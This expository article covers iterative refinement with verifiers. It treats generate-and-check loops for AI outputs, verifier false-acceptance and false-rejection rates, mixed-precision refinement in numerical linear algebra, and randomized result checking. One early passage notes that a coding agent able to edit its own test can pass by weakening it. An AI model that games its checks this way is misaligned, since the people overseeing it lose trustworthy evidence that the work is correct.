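# Iterative refinement of AI outputs with external verifiers, and when the verifier must be more reliable than the generator

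## The refinement loop and the two ways a verifier errs

Iterative refinement is a way to improve on an AI system's first answer. A generator, usually a language model, proposes an answer, and a verifier, or checker, judges it. If the verifier rejects the answer, the generator tries again, and this loop repeats until the verifier accepts an answer or the budget of time, money or attempts runs out. The verifier can be almost anything that returns a judgement, such as a set of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a simulation, a person, a second language model, or the same model reviewing its own work. How much the loop helps depends heavily on the verifier, and several incompatible opinions exist about how good the verifier has to be.

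Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes one that sorts the list and returns the middle entry, which works for 3, 1, 2. A test then runs the function on 1, 2, 3, 4. The median is 2.5, halfway between the two middle entries, but the function returns 3. The test reports the input, the expected value and the actual value, and that message goes back into the model's prompt. The model adds a branch that averages the two middle entries when the list has even length. All the tests pass and the loop stops.

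Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes the same cycle in daily use, in which the agent does the work, runs the check, reads the result, and repeats until the check passes. A user can install a script that stops the agent from finishing while the check fails, but the software sets a budget by overriding the script after eight blocks in a row. A companion course page, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, recommends writing a failing test before fixing a bug, saving it, and barring the agent from editing it. A generator that can rewrite its own test can pass by weakening it, so the check is no longer external in any useful sense.

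### What the verifier does, and what the generator does next

In the median example, the tests determined when to stop refining and showed what was wrong and where. A verifier can also select one answer when the generator has produced several.

Stopping the loop requires a yes or no from the verifier, choosing among candidates requires a ranking, and repair requires the location of the error and preferably a reason. A bare "fail" on ten programs gives no basis for choosing among them, whereas a ranking helps even if the verifier is sure of none. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) divides feedback into single numbers and natural language, and notes that a number is easy to use in a selection procedure but often carries too little information to guide a correction. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes model-based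 scores for ranking candidates without recording what was checked. The verifier in *REPOT* (2026) finds where a plan fails by replaying it in its environment one step at a time. The generator then keeps the part that worked and rewrites only the rest.

After a rejection, the generator can revise the old answer, usually with the feedback in view, or redraw (resample), producing a fresh answer without sight of the old one. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, makes this distinction for code. Blind resampling reuses the original prompt unchanged, while repair adds the failed program and the test output. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), on agents that act by writing programs, treats reflection as a separate method, in which an extra model call criticises the failed program before the next attempt. After two failed corrections, Anthropic advises a hybrid approach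 of clearing the conversation and starting again with a better prompt that includes what was learned from the failures.

Redrawing works only if the generator sometimes gets the answer right unaided, so it depends on coverage, the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exclude generate-and-rank methods from their definition of self-correction because such methods refine nothing and assume a reasonable chance of a correct draw. (Their definition allows outside tools. Here, self-correction means only revision in which the model judges its own answer with no outside information.) Revision can in principle reach answers that the generator would hardly ever produce in one attempt, but it can also spoil correct answers. A round of revision therefore has a correction rate, c, the share of initially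 wrong answers that it makes right, and a corruption rate, γ, the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

Verma points out that comparing a loop with a single attempt does not separate the value of the feedback from the value of trying again.

### One hundred answers

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). If the median tests had used only lists of odd length, the first program would have passed, and the loop would have stopped on a wrong answer. If a test had compared printed text, it might have failed a correct program for printing "2" where the answer key had "2.0".

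Suppose a generator's accuracy, p, is 70%, so 70 of its 100 answers are correct before any check. The verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate, a, is 9 out of 30, and the false rejection rate, b, is 7 out of 70. Each rate is a share of its own row, not of all 100 answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses the more common names, false positive rate and false negative rate.

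A false acceptance ends the loop, so nine wrong answers are treated as finished and never checked again. False rejections send seven correct answers back for another round, which takes time if the generator starts over and risks introducing errors if it revises. On balance this verifier does well, since 87.5% of the accepted answers (63 of 72) are correct, up from 70%.

If a weaker generator gets only 30 of 100 answers right, the same verifier accepts 27 of those and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so only 56% of what it accepts is correct. The verifier's error rates are unchanged, but many more of the answers it checks are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two error rates to show that treating a verifier's acceptance rate as the generator's accuracy gives too high a figure when true accuracy is below 75% and too low a figure when it is above 75%. The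 weaker generator here would appear to score 48% instead of its true 30%.

In practice, a and b depend on the answers being checked. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one, presumably because better generators make more plausible mistakes. Rates measured on one model's output may therefore not apply to another's.

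### What "more reliable than the generator" can mean

The idea that a verifier should be more reliable than the generator it checks has at least three readings, and a verifier can satisfy one while failing another.

The most natural reading is overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In the table that is 63 + 21 = 84 out of 100, against the generator's 70. In general it is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a), and the p in that formula causes trouble. If nearly all answers are correct, a verifier can score well by approving everything. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found something close to this in language models judging feedback on students' programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback and caught under 25% of the invalid kind. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so rates like those give right verdicts about 91% of the time,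 while three faults in four get through. (The 14 judges ranged from GPT-4, released in 2023, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025.)

On another reading, only false acceptances matter. A sound verifier never accepts an answer that violates its specification, the formal or written statement of what counts as correct, so a = 0 against that specification. Suppose such a verifier also rejects half of all correct answers. Of the first generator's 100 answers, it accepts 35, all correct, and rejects the other 65. It judges 65 of the 100 answers correctly, which makes it less accurate overall than the generator. But it accepts no wrong answers, so a generator that can easily redraw can keep trying until an answer is accepted.

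The remaining reading concerns how finely the verifier measures error. Take the equation 3x = 1 and the candidate 0.333. The residual, which is how far the candidate is from satisfying the equation, is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. A checker that keeps two decimal places rounds this to 0.00, which is correct to two places but gives no way to improve the answer. A checker that keeps six places returns 0.001, and dividing that by 3 gives the correction that turns 0.333 into 0.333333. Scores from language models can have the same defect as the coarse checker. Sun and colleagues looked at one model's scores for 180 successful and unsuccessful attempts at computer tasks and found that 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, which leaves little room to tell good attempts from bad ones.

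### From proof checkers to people

*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a trade-off between breadth and reliability in two common kinds of verifier: language models can judge almost anything but are prone to error, while executable checks are reliable but often limited in what they can check.

Proof checkers are among the most reliable verifiers. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Exact recomputation is similarly reliable, as when a claimed factorisation is checked by multiplying the factors. For practical purposes, these verifiers are sound with respect to their specifications. Their weak point is the specification itself. Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean certifies a proof of the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. The statement may also be vacuous, so that a proof of it is worthless, or unprovable,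 so that a correct solution can never pass. *TheoremForge* (2026) addresses this by asking a panel of language models whether each proved statement matches the original problem, but the panel can make mistakes even when the proof checker is sound.

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of notation. On general science questions, the programs reject 42 to 65% of correct answers.

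Test suites produce false acceptances when tests are missing and false rejections when tests are too specific. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, eighty-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a false rejection in that benchmark, which draws on real repairs to open-source software. One task's tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a valid repair that uses another name fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 coding tasks, counting an error only if running code reproduced it, and found 1,091 whose tests reject a legitimate alternative fix. Two separate families of models confirmed 963 of these. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*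 estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken because of overly strict tests, tests that cover too little, or faulty task descriptions.

Building a verifier carefully can greatly reduce both error rates. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a comparison by the company Datacurve, with a language model as the judge, in which SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. The rates for another benchmark, DeepSWE, were 0.3% and 1.1%.

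Even a test suite with no errors of this sort checks only the behaviour someone wrote tests for. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed code changes written by models. According to The Decoder's summary, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

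Simulators have a version of the same problem, because a simulation can match all the past data and still be wrong about what happens when somebody intervenes. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) raises this concern about simulators written by language models. The likely error is falsely accepting a design that works only in the simulation.

Language models used as judges tend to err towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi report that a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on one set of competition mathematics problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) combined reviews from different models and still matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. The prompt also affects this tendency. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), worked examples skewed towards acceptance pushed a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus,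 while an equal skew towards rejection barely changed it. But Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and Gupta and Joshi cite one trained scoring model that accepted just 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on its type. The tendencies listed here are therefore only defaults, and anyone building a loop would do better to measure both error rates than to infer them from the type of verifier.

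Human verifiers also err. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers whether short machine-written statements about what a function does were correct. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements rightly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. This puts *a* at about 51% and *b* at about 26%. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier findings that people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes more effort, which is often when a check would be most useful.

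### Three views of how good the verifier must be

People disagree about verifiers partly because they mean different things by "reliable". In numerical analysis, the study of computing with rounded numbers, the traditional view is that the checker must be more precise than the solver, because a correction can be no more accurate than the error measurement it is based on. People who work with formal proofs care instead about false acceptances. They hold that a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong answer, is enough however weak the generator is, since the generator can keep trying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends that standard to fallible checkers, under which a model may serve as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a fixed bound, whatever strategy the other side uses to persuade it. The most permissive view requires only a checker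 that is better than chance, meaning that it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one (1 − b > a), on the grounds that many weak verdicts can be combined into a strong one. The three views differ on how accurate a verifier must be for a single round to help, whether a model can check its own answers, whether repeated rounds remove or compound the verifier's errors, and why refinement fails on hard problems and on ill-conditioned ones, where small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution.

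## The case that the checker must be more precise, from numerical analysis

The view that the checker must be more precise than the solver is the oldest of the three. It comes from iterative refinement, which *Accelerating the Solution of Linear Systems by Iterative Refinement in Three Precisions* (Carson and Higham, 2017) traces to James Wilkinson, a British mathematician who programmed the method in 1948 and used it with his colleagues on desk calculators and punched-card machines. The generator is a program that solves equations using rounded numbers, and the verifier calculates how far a solution is from satisfying the equations. Mathematicians can bound the errors of both, so they can work out how precise the checker must be and what happens when it falls short.

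### Solve, measure, correct

The method is for systems of linear equations, which textbooks write as Ax = b. A is a square table of known coefficients (a matrix), b is a list of known right-hand sides, and x is the list of unknowns. The loop goes as follows:

1. Solve Ax = b approximately. Call the result x₀.
2. Compute the residual, r = b − Ax₀, which is the amount by which x₀ misses each equation.
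3. Solve Ad = r to get a correction, d.
4. Add the correction: x₁ = x₀ + d.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new solution until the corrections stop helping.

Step 3 works because the error satisfies the same equations as the solution, with r in place of b. If x is the true solution, then A(x − x₀) = b − Ax₀ = r, so solving this system gives the error. The solver will get it slightly wrong, as it did x₀, but a small relative mistake in a small correction has little effect on the result.

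We can solve 3x = 1 again with a crude solver that multiplies by 0.3 instead of dividing by 3. Its first answer is 0.3. The residual is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the correction is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the new answer is 0.33. The next residual is 0.01, which gives a correction of 0.003 and an answer of 0.333. Each round adds a correct digit, even though every division is 10% off. With the two-decimal checker from the earlier example, the answer would stop improving at 0.333.

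Most of the computation is in the first solve. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, splits A into two triangular matrices, L and U, that make the system easy to solve (an LU factorisation). For n equations, this takes a number of operations proportional to n³. Moler points out in *Iterative Refinement for Solutions to Linear Systems* that a program can save the two factors and reuse them for every correction, so each further round takes work proportional only to n². With a thousand equations, a round of refinement takes less than a hundredth of the work of the original solve.

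### Rounding and the condition number

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which is scientific notation in base 2 with a fixed number of significant digits. The number of digits determines the unit roundoff, u, the largest relative error that rounding a number can cause. *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (Carson, 2026) gives the standard rule that each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is between −u and u. In half precision (16 bits per number), u is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, so numbers are accurate to roughly three decimal digits. It is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision (32 bits), 10⁻¹⁶ in double (64 bits) and 10⁻³⁴ in quadruple (128 bits).

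The residual loses more accuracy to rounding than anything else in the loop, because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Suppose b is 1 and Ax₀ is 0.9999999876, so the true residual is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. Eight-digit arithmetic rounds Ax₀ to 0.99999999 and gives a residual of 1.00 × 10⁻⁸, which is almost 20% off. Sixteen-digit arithmetic gets about eight digits of the residual right.

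How much a bad residual matters depends on the equations. Consider the pair x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001, whose solution is x = 1, y = 1. If the 2.001 becomes 2, a change of 0.05%, the solution jumps to x = 2, y = 0. The condition number, κ, is the most by which a problem can magnify small relative errors in its data in this way. For a matrix it equals the size of A times the size of its inverse, where "size" means the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list of numbers. For this pair it is about 4,000. A problem with a large κ is ill-conditioned. (For an AI system's output, the nearest equivalent might be a long argument in which one small slip changes the conclusion.)

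The same pair of equations shows how a small residual can accompany a large error. The candidate x = 2, y = 0 fits the first equation exactly and misses the second by 0.001, yet both unknowns are wrong by 1. The two errors are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the first equation and nearly cancel in the second.

Numerical analysts therefore measure error in two ways. The forward error is the distance from the true solution. The backward error is the smallest change to the equations that would make the computed solution exact. The candidate x = 2, y = 0 has a forward error of 100% but a tiny backward error, since changing one number by 0.05% makes it exact. As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most κ times the backward error. A residual measures the backward error almost directly, but it is a poor guide to the forward error unless κ is small.

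### How the error changes in each round

In the loop, the solver works at precision u_f (f for factorisation), the program stores the solution at the working precision u, and the checker computes residuals at precision u_r. We write e for the current error, x − xᵢ, and ignore constants.

The true residual is Ae. The checker returns Ae + δ, where δ is its own rounding error, with a size of about u_r times the size of A times the size of x. Solving turns this into e plus A⁻¹δ, so the checker's mistake reaches the solution magnified to about κ·u_r relative to x. The solver also makes a relative error of about κ·u_f in whatever it solves for, so it misses a fraction κ·u_f of e. Finally, storing the new solution adds a relative rounding error of u. Dividing everything by the size of x gives

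new error ≈ κ·u_f × (old error) + κ·u_r + u.

The first term shrinks the old error by a constant factor each round, provided that κ·u_f is below 1. The other two terms set a floor on the error, which more rounds cannot lower. Carson and Higham prove a rigorous version of this, in which the speed of convergence depends only on the precision of the solver, and the final accuracy depends only on the precision of the residual and of the stored solution.

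Suppose κ = 10⁵ and both the solver and the stored solution have a precision of 10⁻⁸. The shrinking factor is 10⁵ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻³, and the first solve also has an error of about 10⁻³.

| | Residual at 10⁻⁸ | Residual at 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| First solve | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| After one round | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| After two rounds | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ |

With the coarser residual, κ·u_r is 10⁻³, the same as the starting error, so refinement doesn't reduce the error. The finer residual lowers κ·u_r to 10⁻¹¹, and the error falls until it reaches the precision of the stored answer.

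This makes the traditional view precise. A solver without serious defects starts with an error of about κ·u_f, and the checker contributes κ·u_r to the floor. Refinement can therefore improve on the first answer only if the checker is more precise than the solver (u_r < u_f). Full accuracy, meaning an error of about u, requires κ·u_r to be no larger than u, so the checker must be about κ times as precise as the final answer. In the example that means a precision of 10⁻¹³, so thirteen digits would do nearly as well as sixteen. If κ were 10, computing the residual with the same eight digits as everything else would lose only one digit of accuracy.

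If κ is instead 10⁹, the factor κ·u_f is 10, so each round may make the error ten times larger. This factor doesn't depend on u_r, so even an exact residual no longer guarantees convergence. The solver's corrections may not have a single correct digit, even when it computes them from an exact residual.

Carson and Higham ran this case on a system of 100 equations, with κ between 10⁹ and 2 × 10¹⁰ depending on how one measures size. They stored the solution in double precision but factorised in single precision. The loop did not converge with residuals in either double or quadruple precision. It converged quickly when they moved the factorisation to double precision.

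An exact check can also be insufficient in other kinds of problem. In *Solution Size Growth as an Obstacle to Iterative Refinement for Linear Optimization*, Graven and Nannicini (2026) construct problems for which the corrections can grow exponentially from round to round, even though the algorithm computes every residual exactly. This growth eliminates the promised gain for solvers whose running time depends heavily on the size of the solution.

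These are order-of-magnitude rules, and the strict guarantees cover a smaller range of κ. Wilkinson's condition, as Carson gives it, is 3nuκ < 1. For 100 equations in single precision, that allows κ up to only about 55,000, whereas the rule κ·u_f < 1 allows more than 10⁷. The looser rule seems closer to what happens in practice. Carson and Higham got convergence with a single-precision factorisation at a κ of 6.9 × 10⁷ (measured the same way as the 2 × 10¹⁰ above), although it took many rounds because the shrinking factor was close to 1.

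### Moler's eight equations

Cleve Moler, who published an early analysis of refinement in 1967, gives an example with a known solution. His matrix is the 8-by-8 inverse Hilbert matrix, a standard example of bad conditioning. Its entries are whole numbers, so the computer stores them exactly and all the error comes from solving. The right-hand side has a 1 in the third place and zeros elsewhere, and the true solution is 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on to 1/10.

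Moler solved the system in double precision and then tried residuals of increasing quality. The first unknown, which should be 1/3, came out as follows:

| Step | First unknown |
|---|---|
| First solve | 0.3333333289789291 |
| Corrected with a double-precision residual | 0.3333333396781292 |
| Corrected with an extended-precision residual instead | 0.3333333333333327 |
| Corrected again with an exact residual | 0.3333333333333333 |

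About half of the digits in the first solution were correct. The correction based on the double-precision residual increased the error in each of the eight unknowns by about half. The extended residual, which Moler computed with a routine he calls "triple precision", gave about 14 correct digits in one round. A second round with the same routine did not improve the solution further, because the routine's own rounding errors had become the limit. An exact residual from a symbolic algebra program then brought every unknown to the closest number that double precision can represent.

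The condition number of this matrix is about 3 × 10¹⁰, so the recursion would have allowed an initial error of around 4 × 10⁻⁶. The actual error was about 10⁻⁸. The formula describes a worst case, and the error in individual problems is often smaller, but the formula correctly predicts which residual works.

The relative residual of the first solution, measured against the sizes of the matrix and the solution, was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is smaller than the unit roundoff of double precision. Any program that accepted solutions because their residuals were small would have accepted this one, even though half of its digits were wrong. When Moler recomputed the residual after the successful correction, it was about as large as before, although the solution was now several orders of magnitude more accurate.

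So the size of the residual could not distinguish the bad solution from the good one. The correction depended on the residual's exact digits, which the double-precision calculation got wrong even though it got the overall size about right. A verifier can be used to stop the loop, choose among candidates or guide repair, and here the residual worked only for guiding repair. A verifier that gives excellent feedback for repairs may therefore be unreliable for deciding when to stop.

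The first solution already satisfied the equations to within rounding, so accepting it would have been a false acceptance only if the specification required the true values of the unknowns.

### Refinement in a single precision

The strongest reply to Wilkinson's approach came from within numerical analysis, prompted by changes in hardware. On early computers, calculating the residual in extra precision took no extra work, because the hardware produced the full double-length product of two numbers anyway. By the 1970s many machines no longer did this efficiently, and Moler notes that it was hard to write portable software to do it instead. So researchers asked what refinement could achieve if the residual was calculated in the same precision as everything else.

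Skeel (1980), in *Iterative refinement implies numerical stability for Gaussian elimination*, proved that one round of refinement in single precision is enough to make Gaussian elimination stable "in a very strong ...". A method is stable in this backward-error sense if it returns the exact solution to equations very close to the ones it was given. Ordinary elimination can fail a strict version of this test when the equations are on very different scales, because an error that is negligible next to the largest coefficients may be huge next to the smallest.

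This is consistent with the recursion, because the argument that u_r must be smaller than u_f assumed a solver already as good as its precision allowed. An unstable solver leaves a residual well above the level of rounding, and a same-precision checker can measure a residual of that size reasonably well. Suppose the solver works in single precision but leaves a relative residual of 10⁻⁶. The checker's rounding errors are around 10⁻⁸, so it computes the residual correctly to about two digits, which is enough for a useful correction. With κ = 10⁵, Carson and Higham's theorem for backward errors gives a shrinking factor of about 0.1 per round, so two rounds reduce the residual to about 10⁻⁸. The forward error falls only from about 0.1 to about 10⁻³, because κ·u_r still limits it.

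Carson and Higham find that computing residuals in extra precision improves the backward error little or not at all, so a user who only wants the equations satisfied can do without the more precise checker. *A comparison of mixed precision iterative refinement approaches for least-squares problems* (2024) similarly distinguishes refinement in one precision, which aims to bring an unstable solver up to the standard of a stable one, from extra precision in the residual, which aims to remove the effect of the condition number on the solution.

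One-precision refinement can also help with forward error when the condition number κ overstates the difficulty of a problem. The unrelated equations x = 1 and 10⁻⁸y = 10⁻⁸ together have a κ of 10⁸ only because their scales differ, and each is easy to solve accurately on its own. Carson and Higham's floor uses a refined condition number that is unaffected by such differences in scale. It is never larger than κ, and it is close to 1 for these two equations but much larger for Moler's matrix.

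Researchers still use refinement to repair unstable solvers. The randomised Kaczmarz method solves a large system by picking one equation at a time and adjusting the current solution to satisfy it. *Numerical Instabilities in the Kaczmarz Method and Stabilization by Iterative Refinement* (2026) finds that rounding causes larger errors in this method than the problem's conditioning warrants, and that adding iterative refinement removes the instability.

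### Cheap solvers and better correctors

In the 2000s, processors appeared that ran single-precision arithmetic at least twice as fast as double. Programs could therefore save time by deliberately using a less precise solver. They factorise the matrix, which is most of the work, in single precision and compute the residuals and updates in double. The residual is then no more precise than the stored solution but far more precise than the solver, and the error falls from about κ·u_f to about κ·u, where κ is the matrix's condition number and u_f and u are the unit roundoffs of single and double precision.

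Low precision saves more time now than it did then. By Carson's figures, an NVIDIA H100 chip is about 30 times as fast in half precision as in double. El Capitan, the world's fastest computer when Carson was writing, performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on a standard test that solves a large linear system in double precision. Its effective speed is 16.7 × 10¹⁸ on a version that allows low-precision solving with refinement but still requires double-precision accuracy in the final answer.

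Here a weak generator reaches a high standard with the help of a good checker, but only while κ·u_f stays below 1. κ can be as high as about 10⁸ with a single-precision solver, but only about 10⁴ with a half-precision one. Whether a problem counts as ill-conditioned therefore depends on the solver. According to the 2024 comparison of least-squares methods, a κ of just 10³ can count as ill-conditioned in half precision.

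Carson and Higham's three-precision method goes further by combining a low-precision factorisation with high-precision residuals. Their results, to the nearest order of magnitude, include these:

| Method | Solver | Stored solution | Residual | Largest κ | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One precision | single | single | single | 10⁸ | up to κ × 10⁻⁸ |
| Traditional (Wilkinson) | single | single | double | 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
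| Low-precision solver | half | single | single | 10⁴ | up to κ × 10⁻⁸ |
| Three precisions | half | single | double | 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Three precisions with GMRES | half | single | double | 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |

Across the first four rows, a more precise residual reduces the final error but leaves the largest allowable κ unchanged. Only the last row allows a larger κ for a half-precision solver. Its residual has the same precision as in the row above, but the program computes the correction differently.

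GMRES, the generalised minimal residual method, solves a system of equations iteratively, keeping the residual as small as it can at each step. It can be slow or inaccurate on a badly conditioned system, so Carson and Higham first use the crude factors L and U to transform the correction equation. If the factors were perfect, the transformed matrix would be the identity and the system would be trivial to solve. *Iterative Linear Algebra in the Exascale Era* (Carson, 2019) credits Rump with observing in 1990 that even factors too inaccurate to solve with directly can greatly reduce the condition number. In the test above that failed with both double and quadruple residuals, this transformation cut κ from 2 × 10¹⁰ to about 5 × 10⁴. The loop then reached full double-precision accuracy in two rounds, with five GMRES steps in total and the factorisation still in single precision.

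*A New Analysis of Iterative Refinement and its Application to Accurate Solution* (University of Manchester, 2017) summarizes an earlier paper on the same approach. It reports fully accurate solutions in at most three rounds in every experiment, even for systems of equations so close to having no unique solution that standard theory gave no guarantee. It calls this contrary to the conventional wisdom.

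This approach saves time only if GMRES converges quickly, and nobody can reliably predict whether it will. On one family of very ill-conditioned 100-equation problems, Carson and Higham needed more than 90 GMRES steps per round, so factorising the matrix accurately in the first place would have taken less computation. On another family, with a similarly enormous condition number, they needed seven steps in total.

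How well the corrector works also depends partly on the precision of its own arithmetic. *Mixed Precision GMRES-based Iterative Refinement with Recycling* (2022) gives the largest permissible κ as u^(−1/2) × u_f^(−1) when GMRES multiplies by the matrix at twice the working precision, and u^(−1/3) × u_f^(−2/3) when everything inside GMRES uses one precision. With a single-precision factorisation and a double-precision solution, the limits are about 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁰.

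### For which goal the view holds

The traditional view is provably correct when an accurate solution to an ill-conditioned system is obtained by correcting the previous answer. A language model that scores drafts inconsistently may well impose a similar lower limit on the error, but there is no condition number κ from which to calculate it.

Many users don't have that goal. Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms* opens its chapter on refinement with a warning from the 1979 guide to the widely used software library LINPACK that a highly accurate solution may not be justified when the input data are inexact. If the coefficients come from measurements good to eight digits and κ is 10⁵, the true solution is uncertain in the third digit. A stable solver working in the same precision does about as well as the data allow, and a more precise residual would only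 recover extra digits of a solution to slightly wrong equations.

The result also does not imply that the checker must be more capable than the solver. Computing a residual takes one matrix-vector multiplication and one subtraction, which is far less work than solving the system, and Wilkinson's checker was more precise only because it kept more digits. For AI, this supports giving a verifier better measurements, such as exact test outputs instead of a vague score, but it does not show that the verifier must be a larger model.

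The derivation also assumes that each new answer is the old one plus a correction. If the generator instead discards a rejected answer and draws a new one, the checker's rounding errors don't enter the next attempt. The checker then needs only enough precision to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

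## The case that a sound checker is enough, however weak the generator

When a loop discards each rejected answer and draws a fresh one, a failed attempt only wastes time. A sound checker never accepts an answer that violates its specification, so any answer the loop returns is correct. A better generator makes these answers arrive sooner and cost less, but doesn't make them more reliable.

### How long the loop waits

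Suppose each draw is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker accepts every correct answer. Let E be the expected number of draws. The loop always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p that draw is wrong and an average of E more are needed. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. A generator that is right one time in ten needs ten draws on average, and one that is right one time in 10,000 needs 10,000.

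With a fixed budget of N draws, coverage is the more useful number. All N draws are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Draws (N) | Coverage at p = 0.1 | Coverage at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 44 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 46,050 | almost 100% | 99% |

If generating and checking each candidate answer costs one cent, a correct answer costs ten cents on average from the better generator and $100 from the worse one, but the two answers are equally trustworthy.

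False rejections only increase the number of draws needed. If each draw is correct with probability p and the checker rejects a share b of correct answers, the expected number of draws is 1/(p(1 − b)), so rejecting half of the correct answers doubles that number. With a perfect checker, revision has the same limit as redrawing. Accuracy tends to 100% if every round has the same chance of fixing a wrong answer, which *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes.

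The claim that a sound checker is enough "however weak the generator" holds only if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If a checker accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, then with p = 0.1, about 99% of the answers it accepts are correct. With p = 0.0001, the generator produces 9,999 wrong answers for each correct one, the checker accepts about ten of them, and only 9% of accepted answers are correct. For most accepted answers to be correct, a checker that is only close to sound needs a false acceptance rate well below p, so a weaker generator needs a stricter checker.

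### Checking the result instead of the program

Computer scientists studied this arrangement long before language models. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), proposed checking each result a program produces, because it is hard to prove that the program has no bugs. With high probability, the checker must report a fault if the program's output on the current input is wrong, and must approve if the program is correct on all inputs. The checker must also run much faster than the program it checks, which rules out running a second solver and comparing answers.

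A standard example is a test for matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. An untrusted program receives two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that it says is their product. Multiplying A by B again in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test takes three cheaper steps:

1. Pick a random vector r, with each entry 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip.
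2. Compute Br, multiply the result by A, and separately compute Cr.
3. Accept if A(Br) equals Cr, and reject otherwise.

Each matrix-vector product takes only about n² multiplications. In exact arithmetic, the test never rejects a correct product, because if C = AB, then A(Br) = Cr for every vector r.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns C, which has 51 in place of the 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the test misses the error. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

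The test accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The test passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i, which equals d times the jth coin flip plus terms that depend on the other flips. With the other flips fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes entry i by d, so at most one of the two equally likely values can make it zero.

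Running the test k times with fresh vectors reduces that to 2^(−k), because each run misses the error with probability at most one-half, regardless of the earlier runs. Twenty runs leave less than one chance in a million of missing it. For matrices with 1,000 rows, twenty runs take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary method. Repeating the test with the same vector adds nothing, since r = (1, 0) would miss the error above every time.

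Strictly speaking, the test isn't sound, but its user can make a small enough for a weak generator by repeating the test. With p = 0.0001, thirty runs leave at most about one wrong acceptance for every 100,000 correct ones. The bound holds for any wrong matrix, even one from a program designed to cheat, provided the program has no access to the random vectors before it produces the matrix.

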